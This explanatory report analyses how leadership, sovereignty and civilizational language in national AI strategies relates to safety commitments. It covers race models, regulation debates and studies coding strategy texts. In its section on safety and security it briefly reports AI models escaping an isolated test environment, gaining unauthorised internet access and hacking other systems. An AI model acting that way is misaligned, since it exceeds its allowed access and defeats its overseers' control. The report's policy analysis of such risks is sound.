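# Sovereignty and civilizational language in national AI strategies, and its relation to safety commitments

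## What do states mean by AI leadership, sovereignty and civilization, and what counts as a safety commitment?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims and measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments publish these documents under various titles, such as action plan, strategic programme or policy framework, and use them to announce spending, create offices and signal their intentions to companies and other governments. Most governments also use them to explain why AI matters to the nation. Some write that their country has to win a race, some that it must not depend on foreigners, and a few that AI has to carry the values of their civilization. Many of the same governments have promised to keep AI safe. It is an open question whether those that use this language make weaker safety promises, stronger ones or show no consistent difference, and the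 question is hard to answer without first defining the terms.

### How the strategies spread

In March 2017, Canada published what researchers generally treat as the first national AI strategy. Under the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government put C$125 million into a five-year first phase, mostly for research chairs, training and three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The budget was modest compared with the ambition. According to the University of Waterloo's *Canada funds $125 million pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy* (2017), the money would "cement Canada's position as a world leader in AI".

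China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) give the fullest count of national strategies in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 countries for documents that deal only with AI and cover the whole country, and found 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 countries were preparing one. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute.

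Faveri and Bhasin's definition of a national AI strategy excludes general digital strategies and plans for a single sector, such as a defence ministry's plan for AI. This is sensible for counting strategies, but the excluded documents may contain relevant policy. Faveri and Bhasin found that surprisingly few strategies list national security as a goal, and suggest that governments may deal with it in separate documents. The same could be true of safety, so a national AI strategy that doesn't mention safety is only weak evidence that the state has no safety policy.

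The early strategies were mainly about research money, talent and broad ethical commitments. By 2025 most major economies had updated theirs or were doing so, and Faveri and Bhasin see more emphasis in the newer plans on access to computing power, "sovereign data" and safety frameworks. Governments turned to computing power because training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and few countries have them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at around 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15. A government could think of AI as academic research in 2017, but by 2025 it seemed to depend more on computers that others owned.

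US export controls on advanced chips gave governments another reason to seek AI sovereignty. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, argues that such controls showed other governments how easily a supplier can cut them off. US tariff threats and claims on Greenland then gave even allies reason to worry about being cut off. Data was a related concern, since the text used to train large models is mostly English and Western. Many governments have also passed rules that keep certain data within their borders. Stanford HAI lists 77 such measures in East Asia and the Pacific through 2024, and three in North America.

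Canada shows the change within one country. On June 4, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new strategy, *AI for All*. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes a country "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. The official summary, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), says the strategy also makes security and safety "paramount". Canada therefore moved towards both sovereignty and safety in the same strategy, at least on paper, which counts against the expectation that the two diverge.

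### Leadership, sovereignty and two kinds of civilization

Leadership framing presents AI as a contest in which the country must lead, win or dominate. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state-level AI laws is a clear example. In a sentence quoted by Stanford HAI, the order links leadership to lighter rules, aiming to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

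Claims about AI leadership vary greatly in strength. Most national strategies express some hope of becoming a leader in AI, so a test that treated them all alike would barely distinguish between states. Canada's 2017 claim was about attracting good researchers, and Finland could have the same ambition without taking anything from Canada. Dominance is different because it means having power over others. Only this stronger ambition naturally supports the race argument, the claim that safety rules must be loosened because a rival will otherwise get ahead.

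Sovereignty framing presents AI as a matter of independence from foreign states or companies. In Canada's 2026 strategy, prosperity and sovereignty belong to nations that can "adopt, build, and govern AI on their own terms". The phrase doesn't specify who within a nation sets those terms. In China, according to Tanner and colleagues, "cyber sovereignty" has meant state authority over information since a 2010 white paper, while European officials have used "digital sovereignty" more broadly, to mean a whole society's ability to choose. In practice, the European version may be narrower. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of the literature on AI sovereignty, cites political scientist Daniel Mügge's finding that European debate gives more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens' control. For example, sovereignty policy may benefit a European cloud company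 without giving its users any say.

Civilizational framing is the most slippery of the three, because people use it for two nearly opposite ideas.

In its particular form, the claim is that a country's AI must reflect its own civilization's values. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said Russia can create sovereign AI models "only by relying on our culture, history, linguistic wealth, traditions and traditional values". The translation comes from United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that drew on the published remarks. Putin gave his reasoning a month later at a conference of the Russian bank Sber. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* reports him arguing, roughly, that language models produce much of what people read, so they can influence how people see the world and, in time, the "semantic space of entire countries". On this argument, a country that relies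 on foreign models gives foreigners that influence.

Other governments share the premise, including some that are not authoritarian. Singapore supports the SEA-LION family of models partly to avoid what its backers perceive as a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan built its own model, TAIDE, partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that must follow "core socialist" values. Tanner and colleagues give both examples. Neither project goes as far as Putin does, and some of this is ordinary language policy, because a model that handles Malay or Thai well is useful in its own right. How a government acts on the premise matters more for safety policy. If it dislikes the values in foreign models, it can build another model or require every model on its market to pass a check.

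The universal form treats civilization as something humanity shares, and on its face it invites cooperation. The standard example is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls for AI to develop in a way "beneficial to human civilization". The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an international public good. According to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should increase human well-being and advance human civilization.

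A government can use both forms at once. E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion essay, argues that Chinese officials speak of shared civilization abroad while requiring socialist values from algorithms at home, and that Indian leaders are more direct about wanting AI to reflect India's own heritage. The essay is short and polemical, but readers can check part of its claim against the Chinese initiative of 2023, which combines the appeal to humanity with a demand that AI suppliers respect national sovereignty and strictly obey local law. Because "civilization" alone is ambiguous, the rest of this discussion specifies whether the term is meant in its particular or universal sense.

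### Sovereign AI as a matter of degree

Sovereign AI is a state's attempt to control, to some degree, the chips, data, models and rules on which its use of AI depends. Sovereignty framing is the language states use to describe that effort. The control sought is a matter of degree. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and their definition explicitly excludes complete self-sufficiency.

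The usual way to describe the spectrum is as a stack of layers. Energy and minerals are at the bottom, followed by chips, the data centres and networks that house and connect them, data, the models trained on it, and applications such as a tax office's chatbot. Skilled people and rules are needed at every layer. Controlling one layer does not give a state control of the next. For example, a ministry may run its chatbot in a domestic data centre under domestic law, but on foreign chips and with a model trained abroad. Tran adds that to leave a cloud provider, a public service may have to rewrite its applications, move its data, replace its login and monitoring systems and retrain its staff. In that case, the state has full legal authority over the service but no practical way to change supplier.

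Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the whole AI stack. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which countries identify their dependencies, reduce the worst, and spread the rest among partners. In their ranking, members of the European Union lead at every layer except computing hardware, which is an important exception. Brookings takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in governments not building their own AI systems. Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings, and the conclusion is hard to dispute on the facts. The Tony Blair Institute reaches a similar conclusion, calling sovereignty a "continuum of agency". It also argues that a country which shuts itself off from the best foreign systems loses sovereignty, because it becomes less able to defend itself and run its services.

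Governments fund a narrower range of things than either definition covers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. It listed one project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of the projects that began in the first half of 2026, 80 per cent were infrastructure and 5 per cent were data. Two-fifths of the countries had just one project. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had working programmes for all three of computing power, models and data.

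So in practice "sovereign AI" very often means a data centre. The index has no category for rules, or for the ability to test a model for dangerous behaviour. A government could have an impressive entry in it and employ nobody who can tell whether the model in its data centre is safe. A state could also have rules without a data centre, at least formally, since rules are the only layer that doesn't require a factory or a power station. Enforcing them is harder, and Tran notes that a regulator can have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

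### A ladder of safety commitments

Here, a safety commitment means a stated principle, funded body, voluntary agreement, legal duty or international promise intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems. These commitments vary widely in the burden they place on a government and in the consequences of breaking them, so it helps to treat them as ranked levels.

The lowest level of safety commitment is a principle. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is a good principle, but it doesn't assign anyone to check compliance or set consequences for developers who ignore it.

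The next kind of safety commitment is a funded body. In its 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. Several countries have AI safety institutes, though some have since renamed theirs. Money and staff are harder to fake than a principle, but such a body may have no power to make a company do anything.

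On the third rung, companies agree to do something specific that they are not legally obliged to do. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, covering transparency, copyright and safety. The code is unusual because it is tied to binding law, the rung above. It tells companies how they can comply with duties that the EU's AI Act imposes whether or not they sign.

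Those duties took effect on August 2, 2025. According to Stanford HAI's summary, providers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and disclose information about the models. The duties are legally binding, but the Commission's power to fine these providers began only a year later. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. "The state" in these comparisons is therefore not always one actor, and the strongest duty in a country may come from a regional government while the national government works against it.

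The last rung is an international promise, such as the G7 leaders' June 2025 commitment to coordinate on AI safety, risk management and standards. Its place on the ladder depends on the kind of promise. A treaty with some means of inspection can bind a state more strongly than a domestic law, because a later parliament cannot simply repeal it, but a summit statement binds much less than a national law with fines. Refusals can be more informative than signatures, since signing a statement requires little of a state. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries signed.

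The number of AI laws a country has passed is a poor measure of its commitment to safety. Stanford HAI counted these laws in the G20 countries from 2016 to 2025, and the United States came first with 25, ahead of South Korea with 17. Few people would conclude that the United States has the strictest AI safety regime in the G20. One of its laws makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. That law is reasonable and addresses a real harm, but it has no bearing on whether a frontier model is under control. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

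### Safety, security and control of content

The image law points to a deeper difficulty, which is that "safety" covers at least three separate jobs.

Safety in the narrow sense concerns unintended harm from accidents and loss of control, such as when a system fails in a hospital or an AI agent does something its operators did not ask for and cannot easily stop. Security concerns people who set out to do harm, who may steal a model, break into it or use it to attack something else. Control of content concerns what a system may say or show, whether the state wants to restrict child abuse imagery, election disinformation or criticism of the ruling party.

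Governments freely mix safety and security concerns, and some languages make this easy because one word, such as Chinese *anquan* or Russian *bezopasnost*, means both. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is about two pages long, calls for human control of AI, a common fight against misuse by terrorists, and an end to the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. Canada also mixes these concerns, although English has separate words for them. The opening chapter of its 2026 strategy starts with "safety" and goes on to cover privacy law, deepfakes, children online, foreign interference in elections, cyber threats and the evaluation of advanced models.

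None of this is necessarily deceptive, because the jobs do overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into other systems, which CNAS describes as the first incident of its kind to become public. It was both a loss of control and a security breach. But the jobs need different people, budgets and laws, and a state can be strict about one and careless about another. A ban on deepfakes, for example, would not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping.

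The confusion matters most with values tests, which are official checks that a model's answers conform to values or content rules set by the state. A law that keeps a chatbot off the market until it passes such a test is binding and backed by penalties, so on form alone it belongs near the top of the ladder. Scoring countries by the strictness of their AI rules would therefore mistake control of speech for commitment to safety, and states with strong sovereignty or civilizational language would appear to take safety very seriously. Tanner and colleagues warn that the language of sovereignty and security can give cover to censorship and surveillance.

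A regulator that can require tests before release and withdraw a product could probably use the same powers to stop a dangerous model, which is a reason to look at what the tests contain before dismissing them. But until the regulator uses those powers to look for dangerous capabilities or loss of control, a values test counts here as control of content.

### What would count as an answer

When a state uses more leadership, sovereignty or civilizational framing, do its commitments against serious harm from AI weaken or strengthen, compared with its own past and with other states in a similar position? Certain changes on each rung would be evidence for one answer or the other.

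| Commitment | Signs that it is weaker | Signs that it is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The next strategy omits it or puts growth above it | The government names the harm and an office responsible for it |
| Funded body | Its budget shrinks, or its mandate moves to promoting industry | It has lasting funds and can test models before release |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies drop out and nothing happens | Companies publish results that outsiders can check |
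| Legal duty | Legislators repeal, delay or hollow it out | A regulator investigates and fines |
| International promise | The state refuses to sign, or leaves | The promise has dates, shared tests or inspection |

A government can strengthen and weaken its safety commitments at the same time. If it abolishes a safety duty but doubles the budget of its safety institute, the overall result is "mixed".

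The table also combines three kinds of evidence that should be judged separately: what a document says, what a state binds itself or its companies to do, and what the state then does. Canada's C$50 million is only a statement when it appears in a strategy. It becomes a firmer commitment when Parliament approves the money and the institute has a mandate, and it becomes conduct when the institute tests a model and a company changes something as a result. Tran makes a similar distinction, noting that an official announcement establishes a mandate while an evaluation gives evidence of how things work in practice. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat its map of national strategies as a record of intent, not progress. Faveri and Bhasin, who read 74 of these documents, conclude that governments adopt similar high-level language without making equivalent commitments.

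The wording of a strategy could matter even where no law follows from it. Some scholars whom Tran reviews think that strategies help to bring about the future they describe by shaping what ministries and investors take for granted. But the wording may also matter less than it seems to. A state with no company at the frontier gives up almost nothing when it writes strict duties for frontier models, whereas the United States and China would be binding their own firms. Having an industry to protect might therefore explain both the talk of dominance and the reluctance to regulate. Because this problem affects every comparison between countries, the best evidence would come from a state that changed its language while its industry stayed much the same.

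## How could the language of a strategy change what a state does about safety?

A strategy's wording affects safety only if somebody acts on it. A finance minister might cut a safetyagency's budget because the strategy puts growth first, a company might quote the strategy while lobbying against a bill, or a foreign government might read it and decide to speed up its own AI development. Some reactions would make a state less careful and others more careful, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

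### How a strategy can bring about the future it describes

In *Talking AI into Being* (2021), Bareis and Katzenbach give the most general account of how these documents work. They read strategy papers and related speeches from China, the United States, France and Germany, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and focused more on how the governments argued than on what they funded.

All four governments said much the same thing, that AI is a revolution that will come whatever anyone does and that the nation's wealth and security depend on keeping up with it. They added that the country needs leaders who will take charge, since nobody knows quite how the revolution will turn out. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these claims are inconsistent, because nobody can steer a process that is truly inevitable. The story is still useful to a government, because people who fear mass unemployment or an arms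 race will accept decisions they would otherwise resist, and people who expect a golden age ask fewer questions about side effects.

Governments then fund the future they have described, which makes the story partly true. Companies and researchers follow the funding, and after some years the hope has become a requirement. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "performative lock-in". The effect on safety presumably depends on what the government funded. A state that spends its first billion on data centres will acquire suppliers who want to build more of them, whereas setting up a safety institute will give it staff who want to keep testing models.

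But if four governments tell the same story, that story can't explain why France and Germany now apply binding EU duties to frontier developers while the United States has no federal equivalent. Bareis and Katzenbach also found differences in the futures the governments wanted, from free enterprise in the American papers to social order and monitoring in the Chinese ones, and these might explain more. However, their method is close reading, which cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the politics behind them.

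### The race as a game

Race language has had critics almost since the first strategies appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it makes conflict more likely. The description alone could do some of the same harm by persuading each side that the other is already racing. They therefore looked for ways of presenting AI that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argues that the "AI arms race" narrative misrepresents the risks of AI and adds new ones.

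*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race and predates every national AI strategy. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

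Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Each then chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, but with five teams at that lower enmity it is 60 per cent. If the two teams at maximum enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risks.

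Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds, with a small prize in each and a large one at the end, and assumes that going faster may mean skipping safety steps. In this model, a developer has a reason to cut corners long before anyone is close to winning the final prize.

A simpler example, invented for this report, shows how language can matter. Two equally capable states are racing. As before, each values its own win at 1, the rival's win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, no disaster happens and each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 1 − e/2.

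If only one state cuts safety, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but each win carries a chance d of disaster. It expects 0.8(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − e), or 1 − 0.8d − 0.2e, which is better than mutual care whenever d is below 0.375e. At an enmity of 0.2, the state would accept up to a 7.5 per cent risk of disaster for that advantage. At an enmity of 1, it would accept up to 37.5 per cent. If both states cut safety, neither gains an advantage, and each expects (1 − d)(1 − e/2), which is worse than mutual care.

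What a state expects of its rival matters as much as how it feels about it. With d at 10 per cent and e at 0.2, a state can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| State cuts safety | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In this case, a state does better to match its rival's choice, whether that is to take care or to cut corners on safety. It will cut corners if it believes its rival is more than about 37 per cent likely to do so.

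Rhetoric about rivalry matters in this example only if it raises e or changes what a state believes about its rival. It can't alter the 80 per cent or the true value of d, which depend on the technology. A speech might persuade a government that d is smaller than it is, but that would be an argument about how dangerous AI is. Small changes can be enough. If e rises from 0.2 to 0.3, cutting becomes the better choice even against a careful rival. A president who promises voters dominance may have no plan to cut anything, but officials abroad who hear the promise have some reason to raise their estimate. But another speech has no effect if both governments already assume the worst.

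Role-playing exercises give a rough idea of how people behave in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. The players running companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually needed a government to step in, and even then deception was common. The findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was designed to resemble a race, so it cannot show whether real governments are in one. It does suggest that governments in a race could easily use the language of safety without acting on it.

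### Does the race argument hold up?

In the worked example, cutting safety makes a state faster and winning is worth a good deal. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes both assumptions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper challenges the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight, so a state should win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a durable lead, regulation hinders a state enough to matter in the race, and arriving first brings a net gain in security.

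Abiri disputes the view that a lead in AI will last, which others base on the cost of data centres, export controls on chips and the trouble customers have in changing platforms. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. Computing gets cheaper, developers release or lose their models, and researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them.

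This is the strongest part of Abiri's case, but it isn't conclusive. Two models that both approach full marks on a test will look alike even if one of them is better at harder work. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, though the American lead isn't comfortable. Military uses may also spread more slowly than chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018) suggests that commercial AI might carry military applications quickly from one country to another, or that military versions might be hard to derive from commercial ones, in which case the first country to develop them would keep its advantage for longer.

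Abiri's evidence on the economic effects of regulation comes mostly from industries other than AI. British financial firms that tested products in a regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, got authorisation 40 per cent faster. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri concedes that bad regulation does damage, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

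This evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. The drug figures show that a well-organised regulator is faster than a badly organised one, not that review takes no time. A survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI rules is about investors in digital assets. To show that China does regulate AI, Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. This example counts against the argument, because if leads last only months, a six-month delay can erase a company's entire lead. Quick diffusion therefore makes a lead less valuable but also easier to lose through regulatory delay, so the argument depends on whether being briefly ahead makes a country safer.

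Abiri thinks it does the opposite, and discusses the dangers in the order they might arise. The near-term threats are disinformation and cyberattacks, and the remedies, such as labels that record where an image came from or liability for platforms, depend on regulation. Over the next few years, AI could help more people make biological weapons, and a government without rules for testing models would struggle to notice when a model can do this. The longer-term danger is a system that nobody can control, and a state gains nothing by building one first if it can't recall it.

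Advocates of racing have good replies, and Abiri takes up three of them.

One argument is that democracies must build the most powerful systems first so that authoritarian states don't set the terms. Abiri answers that models leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023, so a country that races without safeguards will supply its rivals. That seems right, though it is mainly an argument for strict security at AI companies. A government could impose such security and still try to be first.

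Another reply is that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so slowing development also slows safety research. Abiri objects that researchers with full access still can't fix deception and similar faults, but that hardly shows they would do as well without access. Abiri's point that regulation need not stop research is more persuasive. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, and the research continued under those rules.

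The hardest objection for Abiri to answer is that if AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, a short lead could widen, while safety discoveries would spread to everyone and give no advantage to those who are careful. Abiri responds that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological technology benefited the countries that complied with them. But chemical weapons don't speed up their own development, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection.

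Abiri leaves a further difficulty open. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, one country's rules will not keep them from spreading elsewhere. Abiri proposes international coordination, but belief in the race makes coordination harder. The argument therefore weakens the claim that deregulation brings security more than it supports the claim that a state can make itself safe by regulating on its own.

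### Security and loyalty as trumps

Securitisation theory offers an explanation for why politicians may accept the race argument without examining its premises. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars in Copenhagen developed it in the 1990s to describe how an issue leaves ordinary politics. A speaker with authority declares that something of great value faces a threat to its existence. The government can then justify measures such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of normal rules, but only if legislators, courts or voters accept the claim.

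In Abiri's account, once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, how strictly to regulate it becomes a question of survival, and leniency becomes the patriotic choice. A legislator who asks for a cost-benefit analysis then looks naive or worse.

In this theory, the exceptional measure depends on what the speaker believes is in danger, so it need not be deregulation. Safety rules look like an obstacle if the fear is that the nation will lose its lead, but the same emergency logic could justify licensing, inspections or a ban if the fear is that AI itself endangers the population. To predict how security language will affect safety, it helps to identify the named threat before counting the alarming words.

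Particular civilizational framing, in which AI has to carry one civilization's values, could weaken safety less visibly. A government that sees foreign values as the main danger in a model will train its examiners to look for them. This work then takes up staff and money that might have gone to testing for loss of control, while officials can still truthfully report that every approved model has passed a safety check. A domestic model may also receive less scrutiny because it is domestic.

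Companies have made a similar substitution without appealing to civilization. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings. Engineers consider a system safe when it meets a threshold for acceptable harm that society set in advance. A developer that uses these terms without such a threshold gives the impression of compliance. A state that replaces dangerous-capability tests with loyalty tests would do much the same on a larger scale and with the force of law.

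### How the same language could make a state more careful

One argument for sovereignty framing is that a state can inspect only what it controls. A foreign company can refuse to hand over a model's internal workings, or withdraw from the market if a regulator insists, whereas inspectors can visit a domestic developer's offices. Tran puts the issue in practical terms, asking whether a ministry can evaluate a system's performance without relying on the supplier, and whether anyone has the authority to correct it. A government that took this kind of sovereignty seriously would have to hire evaluators.

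The language of sovereignty could also weaken a state's commitment to safety. A state that has invested public money and national pride in one company's model may be reluctant to publish its faults. Sovereignty can also turn into a race, although in principle one country can become more independent without making another less so. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model how states build up their own AI capacity and find that an arms race may follow if decisions come to depend on a rival's relative power. Each side then has a reason to damage the other's supply of chips, electricity or skilled workers. Their model is qualitative and they have not tested it against data, but the distinction is useful because "we must be able to run our own systems" leads to different policies from "we must have more than they do".

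A sense of threat can also produce strict rules. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, he developed some of the first formal methods for deciding how safe is safe enough. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that society should set such limits, with engineers supplying the figures. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies that now cite a race with China as a reason to relax standards.

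The Cold War example is only partly reassuring. Abiri cites a Harvard study of the period, which found that the leaders of the American nuclear programme went ahead with weapons tests without understanding the fallout because they worried more about falling behind. Civilian reactors had to meet safety thresholds, while weapons work was treated as urgent. If AI follows that pattern, a state could have strict rules for hospital software and very loose ones for its army.

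The most interesting defence of leadership language is that a developer far ahead of its rivals has time to be cautious and can spend months on testing. That time would be valuable. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) warns of harm from systems that states deploy before researchers have found safe ways to use them, and quotes the view that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible.

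Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the idea that a lead makes room for safety, but the effect shrinks as enmity between teams grows. When all teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. At an enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. So a government that stirs up hostility to win support for building a lead may lose the safety that the lead would have provided.

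There are also practical doubts. The leader has to use its lead to take precautions, and a government that has promised dominance will find it awkward to wait. Rivals may not wait either. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a side that expected to lose often used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

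### Perhaps the words only follow the interests

All of these routes assume that a strategy's language affects what a state does. But if a state with large AI companies would protect them whatever its strategy said, its talk of dominance, sovereignty or civilization may be only a result of its interest in protecting them.

There is a fair amount to support this. Abiri quotes submissions that OpenAI and Google made to the US government in March 2025, in which they invoked foreign competition and also asked for relief from state-level AI laws. Even warnings about AI can serve the industry. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), argues that talk of all-powerful machines encourages nations to compete for them, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. And Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who think race rhetoric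 dangerous, accept that it partly reflects real changes, including China's stated goal of leading the world in AI. (Whether China is in fact racing is a separate question, which the Chinese record has to answer.)

But an argument that begins as an excuse can still have effects. A company that wants lighter rules has a stronger case if it can say that the rules help a foreign enemy, not only that they cost it money, because this may win over legislators who have no stake in the company. Abiri suggests that many such people are sincere, and that they are receptive partly because of what psychologists call "zero-sum bias", a tendency to see one side's gain as the other's loss even where it isn't. Interests and language may therefore work together, which makes it hard to measure what the language adds.

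### What to look for in each country

The routes make different predictions, and most countries' records contain enough laws, budgets and institutions to check at least some of them.

| Route | What should follow if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race argument | The state delays or drops duties on frontier developers and gives a rival as the reason | Talk of dominance grows while those duties stay or increase |
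| Securitisation | Decisions move to security agencies, and exemptions from normal rules widen | Legislators still decide on AI rules through ordinary debate |
| Loyalty to national values | Values tests expand while tests for dangerous capabilities do not | The same regulator begins to test for loss of control |
| Control allows inspection | Money for sovereign AI also pays for evaluators with access to domestic models | The money goes to data centres alone |
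| Threat justifies strict rules | The state makes testing, security or incident reports compulsory for its own developers | It cites the threat only when it restricts foreigners |
| A lead buys time | The leading state tests for longer as its lead grows | It releases systems as fast as it can, however far ahead it is |
| Interests decide | Commitments follow the size and wishes of the industry, whatever the language | Commitments change after the language does, while the industry stays the same |

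Talk of dominance can have caused a government to weaken a safety rule only if the talk came first. But a change of government can bring new language and new policy in the same week, and then the order is weak evidence of cause. Better evidence in such cases is the reasons officials and legislators gave, and whether anyone who had supported the rule changed sides.

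## What have studies of strategy texts found?

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national AI strategies and recorded whether each one contained particular goals, approaches and principles. Becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59 of the strategies, and ethical use of AI is a principle in 68, so most include both. Far fewer have human rights (23) or national security (15) as a goal. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation as a means of reaching their goals, while 71 support national AI research.

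### Leadership and ethics on the same pages

These totals show that at least 53 of the 74 strategies have both a leadership goal and an ethics principle, but don't give the exact number. Only six strategies lack the ethics principle, so even if all six are among the 59 that aim for leadership, the other 53 must have both.

So governments that write about leadership do not simply stop writing about ethics, though there may still be a slight trade-off in wording. If all six strategies that do not endorse ethical AI aim for leadership, then 90 per cent of the leadership strategies endorse it, compared with all 15 of the others. If none of the six aims for leadership, the figures are 100 per cent and 60 per cent, and strategies that aim for leadership are more likely to endorse ethical AI.

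Neither result would show how strong the commitments are, because a strategy is coded 1 whether it contains a paragraph about trust or a promise to hire inspectors and fine companies. Abiri would expect the overlap anyway, arguing that every major state in the arms race professes support for responsible AI while concrete constraints end up "deferred, diluted, or displaced". Ethical language in the strategies doesn't establish that this account is right, since they may be full of such language even if it is wrong.

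Legislation is closer to a real constraint, and the totals here look more promising for the race argument. If at most 29 strategies focus on legislation, at least 30 of the 59 with a leadership goal don't. But the totals don't show whether the 15 strategies without a leadership goal are any better. If exactly 29 strategies focus on legislation, they could include all 15 of these and only 14 with a leadership goal, which would suggest a strong trade-off. All 29 could also have a leadership goal, which would suggest the opposite. Faveri and Bhasin's spreadsheet should contain the answer, because it records both items for every document. Even then, a comparison between 59 documents and 15 has a margin of error of up to about 28 percentage points either way, so only a large gap would mean much.

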